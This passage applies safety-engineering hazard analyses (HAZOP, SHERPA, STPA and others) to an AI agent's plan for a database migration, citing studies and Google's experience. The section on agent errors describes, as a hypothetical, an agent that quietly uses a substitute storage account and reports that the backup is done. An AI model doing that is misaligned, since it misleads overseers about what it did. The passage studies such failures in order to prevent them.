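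Very few studies check a worksheet against what later goes wrong, and Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that studies seldom report fewer failures after an FMEA. Shebl and colleagues made a partial check by comparing the two antibiotic worksheets with three years of the hospital trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. Staff don't report every incident, but omitted doses were the most common type they did report. Both teams had listed doses that were wrong, badly timed or given at the wrong rate. One team mentioned that unclear changes to a prescription might leave a patient with no dose, but neither team listed omitted doses as a failure in their own right.

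## Guidewords and error lists: checking a sequence of actions

Both of Shebl's hospital teams could leave omitted doses off their lists because people doing an FMEA have to think of the failure modes themselves. HAZOP gives a team a fixed set of prompts, called guidewords. One is NO, or NOT DONE for procedures. A team using it would have had to ask what happens if a nurse doesn't give the dose.

### Guidewords in a chemical plant

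A HAZOP team starts with drawings of the plant and divides them into nodes, such as a pipe, a vessel or a pump. For each node, the team writes down what the designers intended. It then combines a parameter, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with each guideword to get a possible deviation. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP* lists the seven most common guidewords as NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, OTHER THAN and REVERSE.

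Combining NO with flow, for example, gives "no flow". The team asks what could cause it, and might suggest a blockage, a burst pipe or a valve closed by mistake. It then records the consequences and any safeguards, such as an alarm. If the safeguards look too weak, the team recommends an action and names someone to carry it out. For REVERSE and flow, the team would consider liquid running backward when the system shuts down.

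Haugen and Rausand want the team leader to have no responsibility for the process, partly because people tend to defend their own designs. The rest of the team needs to know the plant well. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026), a literature review, says that the guidewords reduce the chance of missing an important deviation, but that the results still depend on the team's experience and on accurate documents. Elhosary and Moselhi (2024), in *Automation for HAZOP study*, add that HAZOP teams, like those using FMEA, usually consider single events rather than combinations, and can overlook hazards that no guideword suggests.

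### Guidewords for a written procedure

In a procedural HAZOP, the team works through the steps of a procedure instead of the nodes of a plant. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, call this the oldest form of HAZOP, although the usual history begins with ICI's study of the design of its phenol plant. They say the procedural version grew out of two questions: what happens if someone skips a step, and what happens if someone does it wrong? ICI's engineers then divided these into a longer list of guidewords.

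Bridges and Clark argue that companies should use the procedural version more because most major accidents happen during startup, shutdown or maintenance. Of the 47 major accidents they list, 66% happened during such non-routine work, although a continuous plant typically spends 5% of the year or less on it. They chose the accidents themselves, so the percentage may not be typical. But workers get less practice at non-routine tasks, and some of the usual safeguards may be switched off. A database move is also non-routine, since the company will do it only once.

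Lists of guidewords for procedures vary. The eight used here combine most of Bridges and Clark's list with EARLY and LATE, which Haugen and Rausand include. Before applying them, the team has to break each step into single actions and write down what the step should achieve. For step 2 of the database plan, the intended result might be "no program changes a record in the old database between the start of the copying and the switch to the new one".

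| Guideword | Meaning | What could happen at step 2 (pause writes) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT DONE | Nobody carries out the step | The pause command fails and the agent carries on | The new database misses changes made during the copying |
| PART OF | Only part of the intention is achieved | The website stops writing but the nightly billing job doesn't | Billing records never reach the new database |
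| MORE | The step goes too far or lasts too long | The pause lasts a day instead of an hour | Customers can't place orders |
| EARLY | The step comes too soon | The agent pauses writes long before it is ready to copy | Customers wait longer than necessary |
| LATE | The step comes too late | Copying begins while some writes are still finishing | The new database contains half-finished changes |
| OUT OF ORDER | The step comes before or after the wrong one | The agent pauses writes after the copying | The new database misses changes made during the copying |
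| AS WELL AS | Something else happens too | The pause also blocks requests to stop marketing emails | The company emails people who have refused |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens instead | The agent pauses writes to a test database | The real database goes on changing |

The team can use PART OF to find flaw (a), the billing job, if someone can list the programs that write to the database. The result also depends on how the team has described the step. If the stated intention were only "run the pause command", the command could run correctly and the team would have no deviation to discuss.

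OUT OF ORDER also reveals a weakness that isn't among the four hidden flaws. The plan makes the backup before it pauses writes, so the backup will miss any changes made between steps 1 and 2. Swapping the two steps would fix this. In Bridges and Clark's worked example, a refinery procedure similarly had operators close the feed valves before stopping the pump, which could damage the pump's seals and cause a leak. The team recommended reversing the order, as the operators usually did anyway. An agent running a script would follow the written order, even where experienced workers may quietly correct it.

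The refinery team also found that the procedure's instruction to "block in" a valve was unclear, because someone in the control room might not realise that this included commanding the valve to close. "Pause writes" is similarly ambiguous, because an executor could take it to mean only that customers can't change anything on the website.

### Deleting the old database

For step 6, the intention might be "remove the old database, and nothing else, once the company no longer needs it".

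| Guideword | What could happen at step 6 (delete the old database) | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| NOT DONE | The old database remains | The company pays for storage and keeps personal data it no longer needs |
| PART OF | A second copy of the old database remains | Personal data stays where nobody is looking after it |
| MORE | No separate meaning for a single deletion | None |
| EARLY | The agent deletes the database before people have used the new one for long | Errors in the copy come to light when the originals are gone |
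| LATE | The agent deletes the database months later | The billing job has added more records that the company will lose |
| OUT OF ORDER | The agent deletes the database before checking the copy | Nobody can compare the copy with the originals |
| AS WELL AS | The deletion also removes the backup | The company can't restore anything |
| OTHER THAN | The agent deletes the new database | The website stops working and the company loses recent changes |

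Flaw (c), the misplaced backup, is much easier to find here than in the FMEA, where the analyst had to think five steps ahead. When the team applies AS WELL AS to step 6, they only have to ask what else the deletion will remove, and then look in the storage account.

Some combinations of step and guideword aren't worth discussing, such as MORE in this table. Safety Solutions' *How to Run an Efficient Procedural HAZOP Without Missing Real Risks*, a consultancy's guide, also suggests passing quickly over delays, because waiting is usually harmless when nothing is changing. In the database plan, the billing job adds records every night, so a delay may not be harmless, but a team that didn't know about the job would probably skip the row.

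EARLY only partly helps the team find flaw (b), the weak check. It draws attention to errors that people might discover after the deletion, and the team may then ask how the agent will look for them beforehand. But the team could just as easily note that step 4 checks the copy and move on.

No guideword leads directly to flaw (d), because deleting the consent records does not deviate from a plan to delete everything in the old database. A more precise intention, such as "delete only records that the new database already holds", might help. AS WELL AS would then prompt the team to compare the two databases, and someone might notice that the consent records were missing from the new one. But a team careful enough to write that intention would already suspect that something might be missing.

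This difficulty comes from the method's purpose. Bridges and Clark use a procedural HAZOP to find out what happens when people don't follow a procedure, not to check whether the procedure is right. They recommend it only for procedures that are more than 80% accurate, and advise companies to correct less accurate ones first. The accuracy of an AI's plan may be unknown. The misplaced backup and the lost consent records both cause harm when the executor follows the plan exactly.

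Some less common guidewords deal with faults in the procedure itself. Bridges and Clark include an optional one, MISSING, for a step or precaution that the procedure leaves out. At step 6, it might prompt the team to add "ask each department what it still needs from the old database", which could reveal the consent records. Haugen and Rausand reproduce a list adapted from the human-reliability specialist Barry Kirwan. It includes WRONG ACTION, for an incorrect instruction, and INTERFERENCE EFFECTS FROM OTHERS, for disruption by people working at the same time. A team could also find the billing job with INTERFERENCE EFFECTS FROM OTHERS if they applied it to other programs as well as people.

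### The cost of checking every step

Eight guidewords and six steps make 48 combinations. A procedure with dozens of steps has hundreds, and Safety Solutions warns that a team that works through them all will get tired and bored. Companies sometimes attempt the full analysis anyway. Bridges and Clark describe a team that applied the longer list of guidewords to about 700 steps at a Phillips polyethylene plant in Texas, which had been rebuilt after a fatal accident in 1989. The team met for 40 hours a week for two and a half weeks, or between eight and nine minutes per step. It recommended larger relief valves and new interlocks (devices that block an action in unsafe conditions), and had some sections of the plant redesigned.

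For less dangerous procedures, Bridges and Clark reduce the list to "step not performed" and "step performed wrong". They estimate that using this shorter list for many of the tasks at the Phillips plant would have cut the meetings to less than two weeks, "with little or no loss of thoroughness". This is their judgement as practitioners, and no second team repeated the analysis with the shorter list. For the simplest tasks, they consider the task as a whole and ask which mistakes could lead to the consequences that concern them.

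Another shortcut causes trouble in the database plan. Safety Solutions, like Bridges and Clark, advises teams not to apply the guidewords to steps that begin with words such as "check" or "verify", because these steps are safeguards that the team will come across when it analyses the actions they protect. At step 3, for instance, PART OF might produce the deviation "the agent copies only the first twenty characters of each address". The team would list step 4 as the safeguard and might well see nothing more to do.

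The shortcut is reasonable when a check is as simple as seeing that a valve is closed. It is riskier when an agent has written the check, perhaps with the same misunderstanding that caused the original error. A team can still save time by leaving check steps out of the main analysis, but whenever it lists a check as a safeguard against a deviation, it should ask whether the check would detect that deviation. For example, a row count wouldn't detect shortened addresses.

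### Lists of human errors

Specialists in human error have developed more detailed lists. David Embrey introduced one of the best known, SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), in 1986. An analyst using SHERPA begins with a hierarchical task analysis, which divides a goal into smaller goals and then into single operations, and sets out their order. The analyst then places each operation in one of five classes and considers the errors listed for that class. The five classes contain 24 errors in all, as the table of error codes in *Human reliability analysis of bronchoscope-assisted percutaneous dilatational tracheostomy* shows.

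| Class | Some of the errors listed | Example from the database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Left out, mistimed, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object | Copying records from the new database to the old one |
| Retrieval | Information not obtained, wrong or incomplete | Listing only some of the programs that write to the database |
| Checking | Left out, incomplete, wrong check, wrong object | Counting rows instead of comparing records |
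| Selection | No choice, wrong choice | Putting the backup in the account that step 6 deletes |
| Communication | Information not passed on, wrong or incomplete | Not telling the planner about the consent records |

All four hidden flaws fit the table, but classifying a known flaw is much easier than predicting it. Only the row count belongs to an operation that the plan describes. The others began when someone gathered information, chose a storage account or failed to speak to the planner. A task analysis that covers only the six steps would miss most of this, so the analyst should also include the work of preparing the plan.

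SHERPA has a separate class for checks, so an analyst who reaches step 4 has to consider "wrong check on right object", which describes flaw (b) well. A procedural HAZOP team following the usual advice would skip step 4.

The analyst keeps only the errors that seem credible. For each one, *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck* (Harris, Stanton and colleagues) records the consequence, any later step at which someone could correct it, a rough rating of its probability and seriousness, and a remedy. In one example, a pilot trying to enter a new speed turns the heading knob instead. The autopilot would then steer toward the number entered as if it were a heading, taking the aircraft off its approach. When the researchers surveyed pilots of that aircraft, 78% admitted having made this mistake.

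The remedy may be to change the equipment. Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated in the 1940s why pilots often raised the landing gear after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The two switches were identical and side by side. Chapanis proposed separating them and making them look different, or disabling the landing-gear switch once the aircraft was down. Similarly, the company could give its two databases very different names and block step 6 until someone has restored the backup from another account.

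### Error rates and working conditions

An analyst who wants probabilities can use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which came from the American nuclear industry. The analyst takes a basic error rate for each action, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results in an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each action.

Bridges and Clark put the chance of a mistake in following a procedure at more than 1 in 100. When people are tired, rushed or out of practice, they say, it can reach 1 in 10 per task. If every task has the same chance of error *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* tasks is:

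*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Treating the six steps of the database plan as six tasks gives about 6% when *p* is 0.01 and 47% when it is 0.1, so the result depends heavily on which rate the analyst picks.

It also depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the copying goes wrong once in 100 moves and the check misses one bad copy in ten. Multiplying the two gives one unnoticed bad copy in 1,000 moves. But if one agent wrote both scripts and assumed that only the number of records mattered, the check would miss every shortened address, and the chance would stay at one in 100. THERP lets analysts adjust for this dependence, but they have to recognise it first.

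The Phillips plant commissioned a similar calculation for the maintenance task that had led to its accident. Bridges and Clark report that it showed the risk to be low as long as the new safeguards were maintained, and that it led to few changes in the procedure or equipment. The earlier HAZOP had already led to most of the improvements. Harris and colleagues used ratings of low, medium or high instead of numerical probabilities, because the aerospace industry distrusts such figures for crew errors. They also pointed out that any total will be too low if the analyst has missed an important error.

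CREAM, the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, gives more weight to working conditions, which its creator, Erik Hollnagel, thought analysts often paid too little attention to. The analyst considers factors such as the time available, the person's training, the quality of the procedures and how many goals the person has to pursue at once. Stanton and Baber mention a 68.6% match between the outcomes Hollnagel and colleagues predicted with CREAM and the actual outcomes. That figure alone doesn't show whether an analyst would have done worse without the method.

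### How many errors analysts predict

In one of the more detailed tests of SHERPA, Harris and colleagues trained eight engineering graduates, none of them an expert in aviation or human error, and asked them to predict the errors that pilots would make during an automatic landing. Separately, 46 pilots reported the errors that they or colleagues had made in the same aircraft. The analysts' combined predictions included 52 of the 57 types of error that the pilots reported, and four that no pilot reported.

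Individual analysts were less successful. The researchers scored them with a sensitivity index:

*S* = ½ [*H* / (*H* + *M*) + 1 − *F* / (*F* + *C*)]

Here *H* is the number of errors correctly predicted, *M* the number missed, *F* the number of false alarms and *C* the number of errors correctly ruled out. Perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing at random scores 0.5 on average. The pooled predictions scored about 0.9. In the researchers' table, individuals averaged 0.68 at the first attempt and 0.71 four weeks later, better than guessing but well below the pooled score.

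Individual results also varied widely. On the first attempt, one analyst correctly predicted 38 errors and missed 66, while another predicted 83 and missed 21. These tallies can't have been counted on the same basis as the pooled ones, because even the analyst with the fewest false alarms had 29, compared with four for the whole group. But the gap between the two analysts suggests that an approver shouldn't rely on one person's list.

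The pooled result may make SHERPA look better than it is, too. The researchers used their task analysis to write much of the pilots' questionnaire, and gave the same task analysis to the people making the predictions. This made the predicted errors more likely to match the reported ones. Pilots could add errors that weren't on the questionnaire, but people are less likely to report something that a questionnaire doesn't mention.

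Stanton and Baber compared SHERPA with a less structured approach. They asked 108 students to predict the mistakes people would make when buying chocolate from a vending machine. All the students had a lecture and watched a video on human error. One third then made predictions without a set procedure, one third learned SHERPA, and one third learned TAFEI (Task Analysis for Error Identification), which examines the states a machine can be in and how a user can move it from one to another. Observers had watched 75 purchases and recorded nine types of error.

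The SHERPA group correctly predicted more of these errors than the other two groups, but had more false alarms than the TAFEI group. Stanton and Baber attribute the false alarms to the long list of possible errors, which encourages beginners to include anything that might happen. The SHERPA and TAFEI groups had an extra hour of training, which may explain some of their advantage over the unstructured group.

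They also describe an earlier test in which an expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error at London Underground ticket machines. Observers saw nine of these in more than 300 purchases. An expert using TAFEI predicted ten, and observers saw all ten. Only one expert used each method, so the difference may be due to the experts as much as the methods.

All of these were familiar tasks with controls that the analysts could see or study in photographs. The researchers could also observe users or ask them about past mistakes. A plan that an AI has just written has no history of use to study, and much of what could go wrong may depend on systems the analyst has never seen.

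### Which errors carry over to AI agents

Early versions of SHERPA linked each error to a psychological cause, but later versions dropped these links. The change makes the list easier to apply to AI agents, because an analyst can write "check left out" without knowing why the agent left it out.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes errors made by agents, which can be compared with the human lists. The study covers 900 execution traces, which are complete records of what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. Three language models each made 30 attempts at each of ten kinds of office task, such as creating files, finding lines in a long document, calculating figures from spreadsheets and querying databases. Roig read every trace and derived the error categories from them instead of starting with a list.

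The models had four failure patterns in common. They acted before finding out what they needed to know, for example by guessing a database's structure instead of inspecting it. When something they needed was missing, they substituted a plausible alternative. Irrelevant data led them to wrong conclusions. On demanding tasks, they sometimes produced commands that the tools couldn't read, got stuck in loops or failed to recover from mistakes.

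The table compares these and some other errors with the closest human ones. The matches are judgement calls, and some are looser than others.

| Error | Closest human error | Does it apply to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a database's structure | Information not obtained | Yes |
| Using irrelevant data | Wrong information obtained | Yes |
| Reasoning correctly but giving the wrong output | Wrong operation on right object | Yes |
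| Replacing a missing item with a plausible one | Right action on wrong object | Yes, but the human error doesn't describe it well |
| Writing a command that the tool can't read | No close match | Yes, new |
| Repeating the same output in a loop | Operation too long | Yes, with a new cause |
| Misaligning a control | Misaligned | Only if the agent controls a robot or other machine |
| Making mistakes through tiredness or boredom | A working condition rather than an error | No |

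The retrieval errors carry over best. Two of Roig's scenarios required particular lines from a long text file, and tested whether the models would use their tool for reading those lines or guess. In others, the models had to work out which database tables were relevant. An agent preparing the database plan could make the same kinds of error by assuming that only the website wrote to the old database, or by consulting an out-of-date list of programs.

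Some working conditions that lead to human error can affect software agents too. Bridges and Clark name unclear or inaccurate procedures as the most commonly cited root cause of accidents, and an agent can misread an ambiguous instruction just as a person can. Complicated tasks cause trouble for both. Lighting, noise and illness don't affect an agent, so an analyst can ignore them there, but they may still matter for a person who has to supervise the work or approve the plan.

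Substitution deserves more attention than the human error lists give it. The pilot who turns the heading knob by mistake meant to turn another knob that was there, but Roig's models used a substitute so that they could continue when what they were looking for was missing. If the instructions in the database plan were to put the backup in a separate account that nobody had created, the agent might use the old database's account instead and report that it had made the backup, which would be another way to arrive at flaw (c).

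The usual advice about OTHER THAN could cause a team to miss this. Safety Solutions recommends considering only actions that someone might reasonably confuse with the intended one, such as starting the main pump instead of the standby pump. The analyst should also ask what an agent would do if the item it needed didn't exist. A useful safeguard would be to instruct the agent to stop and report a missing item, and to check separately that it used the right one.

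Agents should be allowed to improvise in some cases. In one of Roig's tasks, they had to create files in a folder without being told that it didn't exist, and the right response was to create the folder. Bridges and Clark similarly say that people can usually compensate when about 5% of a procedure is wrong. Improvising becomes a problem when an agent replaces a missing item with something the user wouldn't accept and doesn't mention it.

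Error rates may be easier to measure for agents than for people. The benchmark Roig used contains about 240 attempts by each model at each scenario, and a company could test its own agent repeatedly on a copy of its database. But those rates would apply only to that model, in similar conditions. Roig notes that some newer models did worse than their predecessors, so a company would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. Several copies of one model also wouldn't provide the variety of several analysts, because the copies may well share the same mistaken assumptions.

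Roig's categories are therefore more useful than any particular error rate. Roig tested three models from 2025, Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, without extended reasoning. More capable agents may issue fewer malformed commands but still act on a wrong assumption about a company's systems. The tasks were also short, with at most 20 rounds of output, and ran in isolated test environments, so there was little opportunity to observe latent failures, such as a missing billing record discovered months later.

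Testing the human lists directly would be fairly simple. Analysts could use SHERPA to predict errors in Roig's ten scenarios, and researchers could compare the predictions with the traces, much as Harris and colleagues did with pilots. A second group could use a list that included substitution, loops and malformed commands. Comparing the two groups' results would show whether these additions help analysts predict more errors or only produce more false alarms.

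Even a complete list of errors would miss some ways a plan can fail. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* concludes that the field has to look beyond individual errors to the failure of whole systems. The loss of the consent records could be one such failure, because the department that knew about them may have had no reason to know about the move.

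## System-theoretic process analysis: looking for unsafe control

Step 6 destroys the consent records without any failure or error, so an analyst who looks only for failures and errors will miss the problem. STPA is based on a theory of accidents that covers such losses as well as those that begin with a broken part.

### Accidents as a loss of control

In Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident happens when the people, software and rules responsible for a limit, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, don't enforce it. A broken part is only one possible reason for this. Engineers who instead see an accident as a chain of failures try to prevent it by making parts more reliable or putting barriers between the events.

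Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the landing legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers who examined the sensors and the software separately could have found nothing wrong with either. Similarly, deleting an old database and keeping a backup in the same storage account are each harmless alone, but can be unsafe in combination.

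An analyst using STPA describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person, program or organisation) gives commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about the state of that process. The controller chooses commands based on its process model, which is its set of beliefs about the state of things. In a program, a "belief" may be just a stored value.

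Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 accident in Moscow in which wrong process models contributed to the crash. A Tupolev aircraft touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches on its wheels didn't register its weight. Without that signal, the thrust reversers wouldn't deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The added power drove the aircraft forward, and it eventually hit an embankment.

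In a 2024 article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google list four conditions for control that Leveson adapted from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a model of the process and a way to observe its state. When the AI agent pauses writes, its goal is to keep the records from changing. But its command doesn't stop the billing job, its process model doesn't include the job, and it receives no feedback about what the job writes.

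### Defining losses and hazards

STPA has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and writes scenarios that explain how those actions could happen.

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas recommend listing everyone with a stake in the system and asking what each of them values. For the database move, this would include the company and its customers. The analyst might write down three losses:

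- L-1: The company permanently loses customer or billing records.
- L-2: The company breaches its customers' privacy, for example by contacting people who have refused.
- L-3: Customers can't use the website for a long time.

The hazards are states of the whole system. The labels in brackets show which losses each one can lead to:

- H-1: The website relies on a database with missing or wrong records [L-1, L-2].
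- H-2: The company has no recoverable copy of information it still needs [L-1, L-2].
- H-3: Personal data remains in a place that nobody looks after [L-2].
- H-4: Customers can't place orders [L-3].

Leveson and Thomas advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because "the database is in an unsafe state" gives the analyst nothing specific to prevent. They also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and adding detail later.

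The analyst then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint. H-2 becomes "the company must have a recoverable copy of all information it still needs". A constraint can also cover what must happen if prevention fails, such as "if records are missing from the new database, someone must find out while the originals still exist". The database plan doesn't meet this constraint, because its only check before deletion is a row count.

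Asking what customers value gives the analyst a reason to think about consent before looking at the plan's steps, but it doesn't reveal where the company keeps the consent records.

### Drawing the control structure

In the diagram of a control structure, controllers with more authority go higher up. Commands are arrows pointing down, and feedback arrows point up. For the database move, the same information fits in a table:

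| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator | AI agent | Approve the plan, stop the agent | The agent's report after each step |
| Administrator | Billing system | Change its schedule or the database it uses | A message each morning that the job has run |
| AI agent | Old database | Back up, pause writes, copy, delete | Success messages, number of rows |
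| AI agent | New database and website | Load the records, switch over | Success messages, number of rows |
| Billing system | Old database | Write the night's charges | Confirmation of each write |

Two controllers, the agent and the billing system, act on the old database, and neither receives information about the other. Leveson and Thomas note that this kind of flaw may become obvious as soon as someone draws the control structure. The administrator could coordinate the two, but each reports only on its own work.

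An arrow in the diagram shows that a controller can send a command, but the command may not be carried out. The analyst therefore can't assume that writes will stop when the agent sends a command to pause them.

Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure doesn't usually capture physical relationships, such as how close two components are. Flaw (c), the misplaced backup, is a similar problem of location, because the backup and the old database share a storage account. A diagram of commands and feedback wouldn't necessarily show this.

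### Finding unsafe control actions

The analyst now considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The controller might not give the command when it is needed, or might give it when it would be harmful. It might give the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. A command that continues over time might stop too soon or last too long.

Every entry lists the controller, the command, how the command is unsafe, the context and the resulting hazards. Leveson and Thomas stress the context because engineers wouldn't include a command that was always unsafe.

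| Type | Pause writes | Delete the old database |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't pause a program's writes when that program can change records during the copying [H-1] | The agent doesn't delete the database when the company no longer needs anything in it [H-3] |
| Given | The agent pauses the billing job's writes when the job has nowhere else to record the night's charges [H-1] | The agent deletes the database when it or its storage account holds information that exists nowhere else [H-2] |
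| Wrong time or order | The agent pauses writes after the copying has started [H-1] | The agent deletes the database before anyone has compared its contents with the new one [H-2] |
| Wrong duration | The agent ends the pause before every program uses the new database [H-1], or continues it for hours after the copying has stalled [H-4] | Doesn't apply to a single command |

Blocking the billing job during the move could address flaw (a), but the job would need to save the charges and try again later. Otherwise the block could also lose them, as the entry for giving the pause command shows.

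STPA differs most from the procedural HAZOP in how it analyzes deletion. No HAZOP guideword led directly to the consent records, but STPA requires the analyst to describe circumstances in which a correct deletion would do harm. This leads the analyst to ask what the database and its storage account contain that exists nowhere else. An analyst who looks in the account will find the backup. One who compares the two databases may notice the consent records, but would still have to ask other departments whether they have a copy.

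"Pause writes" has a duration if the agent holds the pause until it is ready to let writes resume. If the agent instead sends separate "pause" and "resume" commands, the analyst covers the same problems by asking whether "resume" could come too early or too late. A deletion would also have a duration if the agent removed the database in stages, because it might stop halfway.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even when a safeguard exists, because in the worst case the safeguard won't work. A HAZOP team might accept step 4 as the safeguard against shortened addresses. An analyst using STPA keeps "the agent deletes the old database when the new one has wrong addresses" on the list and has to explain how it could happen despite that check.

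### Writing the causal scenarios

In the last step, the analyst explains why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not have its intended effect. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop by MIT and Google, sort the explanations into four classes. (This is Theo Klein, a Google engineer, not the Klein who introduced the premortem.) For the failure to stop the billing job's writes, they might be:

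- **Decision:** The agent sees the billing system on a list of programs but assumes that it only reads the database.
- **Feedback:** The agent receives a list of programs that leaves out the billing system.
- **Delivery of the command:** The agent tries to pause all writes, but the command reaches only the website.
- **Response:** The old database receives the command but exempts the billing system because of its special permissions.

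The analyst then develops these into specific scenarios. One that exposes the billing job might read:

*In the afternoon, the agent asks which programs are connected to the old database. The billing job connects only at night, so the list contains just the website. The agent pauses the website's writes, receives a success message and treats the database as unchanging. It copies the records that evening. During the night, the billing job writes new charges to the old database, but the agent receives no feedback about this. The next morning, it switches the website over and deletes the old database, including the charges [H-1, H-2].*

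Leveson and Thomas warn against listing isolated causes, which here would mean writing only "billing job not paused". They say this essentially turns the exercise into an FMEA of single failures and makes combinations easy to overlook. The loss here depends on the combination of when the agent makes its query, the job's schedule and the missing feedback.

The scenario also helps the analyst to write a better safety constraint. "The agent must pause every connected program" would be inadequate, because the billing job isn't connected in the afternoon. A stronger version would be:

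*The agent must not start copying while any program with permission to write to the old database can still do so. It must not delete the old database until all those programs use the new one.*

The agent also needs a warning if anything writes to the old database after the copying starts. Without that feedback, it can't determine whether the constraint still holds.

Flaw (b) is another feedback problem. The agent takes two equal row counts as evidence that the copy is good. An analyst working through the feedback class would ask how the counts could match when the records were wrong, and one answer would be that addresses had been shortened.

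Thomas and colleagues work through a similar case in which an engineer needs to return a faulty online service to its previous version. The command might have no effect if, for example, the old version needs a database version that no longer exists. Step 6 creates the same difficulty, because once the agent has deleted the old database, nobody can solve a problem with the new one by switching the website back.

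### Experience at Google

*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) reports that Google first used STPA in 2020. Its main example is a system that adds road closures to Google Maps. The system receives regular lists of closures from another organisation, compares each list with the previous one and sends any changes to the map.

The engineers found a flaw in this design before anyone had built it. Suppose a new list includes a closure on 25th Street, but the attempt to add it to the map fails. When the next list arrives, 25th Street is on both lists, so the system detects no change and never tries again. Drivers could keep receiving directions down a closed street. The program that compares the lists has a wrong process model because it treats the previous list as an accurate record of the map. The AI agent would make a similar mistake if it treated its own log of successful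 commands as a description of the databases.

In *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, a 2025 Google podcast, Klein says that colleagues had already approved the road-closure design. The first 90-minute session turned up three gaps. Five engineers eventually spent a total of about 27 hours examining roughly a fifth of the control structure and fixing the seven design flaws they found. The fixes required changes only to the design document.

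A 2021 outage shows what can happen when feedback is missing. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a program that reduced the computing resources reserved for a service if the service consistently used less than its share. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new limit well below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the reduction so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone, and the reduction caused a significant outage. The company in the database example could make the same mistake if it kept the old database for a month before deleting it but didn't ask anyone to compare it with the new one.

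Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that Google has found hundreds of scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with each analysis taking engineer-weeks. They also say engineers often understand a system's commands better than its feedback. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus gives an example with only four controllers and processes, where drawing the control structure was enough to reveal missing feedback.

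These accounts show that experienced engineers can use STPA to find real flaws in software designs, but not how much of the benefit comes from STPA. Google didn't have a comparable group spend another 27 hours on an ordinary review of the road-closure design, which might have revealed some of the same flaws. Thomas and colleagues say that a major outage was prevented, but no one can confirm that it would have happened. They also say that STPA had several times identified critical flaws weeks before they led to major outages. This is better evidence, since the outages did happen, but they don't say how many other predictions weren't followed by an outage.

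### Trials with regulators

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Specialists from American, European and Brazilian authorities, NASA and the UN's aviation agency applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They learned only afterwards about safety problems that had emerged in use. The specialists found real flaws in design, requirements and human interactions that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked.

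Withholding the later problems was a good precaution because it kept hindsight from guiding the analysis. But the published findings rely heavily on the specialists' opinions from surveys and interviews. For example, most believed that STPA would catch the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX's automation and human factors more reliably than current practice. Thomas, the report's lead author, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

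Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports similar results from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Fifty-nine staff attended seminars and workshops, and participants found real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed. They concluded that people need hands-on practice with an expert facilitator to become proficient.

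*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) compared STPA with two other methods based on whole systems, and its results were less favourable. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. Reliability here means how closely the same person's results agree when they repeat an analysis. STPA's longer list of risks is therefore less reassuring, because the same analyst might produce a noticeably different list next time.

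Interest has since spread to AI companies. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, proposes using the method in their safety frameworks, which at the time didn't describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

### Objections and replies

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 causal scenarios (20 × 4 × 4). In this calculation, the total grows in proportion to the number of commands, although the paper describes the growth as potentially exponential. Even so, the six-step database plan would have 96 scenarios if each step were a single command, which is a lot of analysis for a job the company will do once.

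Leveson and Thomas reply that analysts should start with a simplified structure and add detail only where they need it. An analyst can treat two or three pilots as one flight crew, or several cockpit controls as a single command to climb. Leveson and Thomas also claim that STPA takes much less time and money than traditional methods. Google's experience supports the advice to simplify, since its control structures typically contain 10 to 15 boxes. But its engineers rarely finish an analysis, and Holthaus reports that most people who attended its workshop didn't later try STPA on their own systems.

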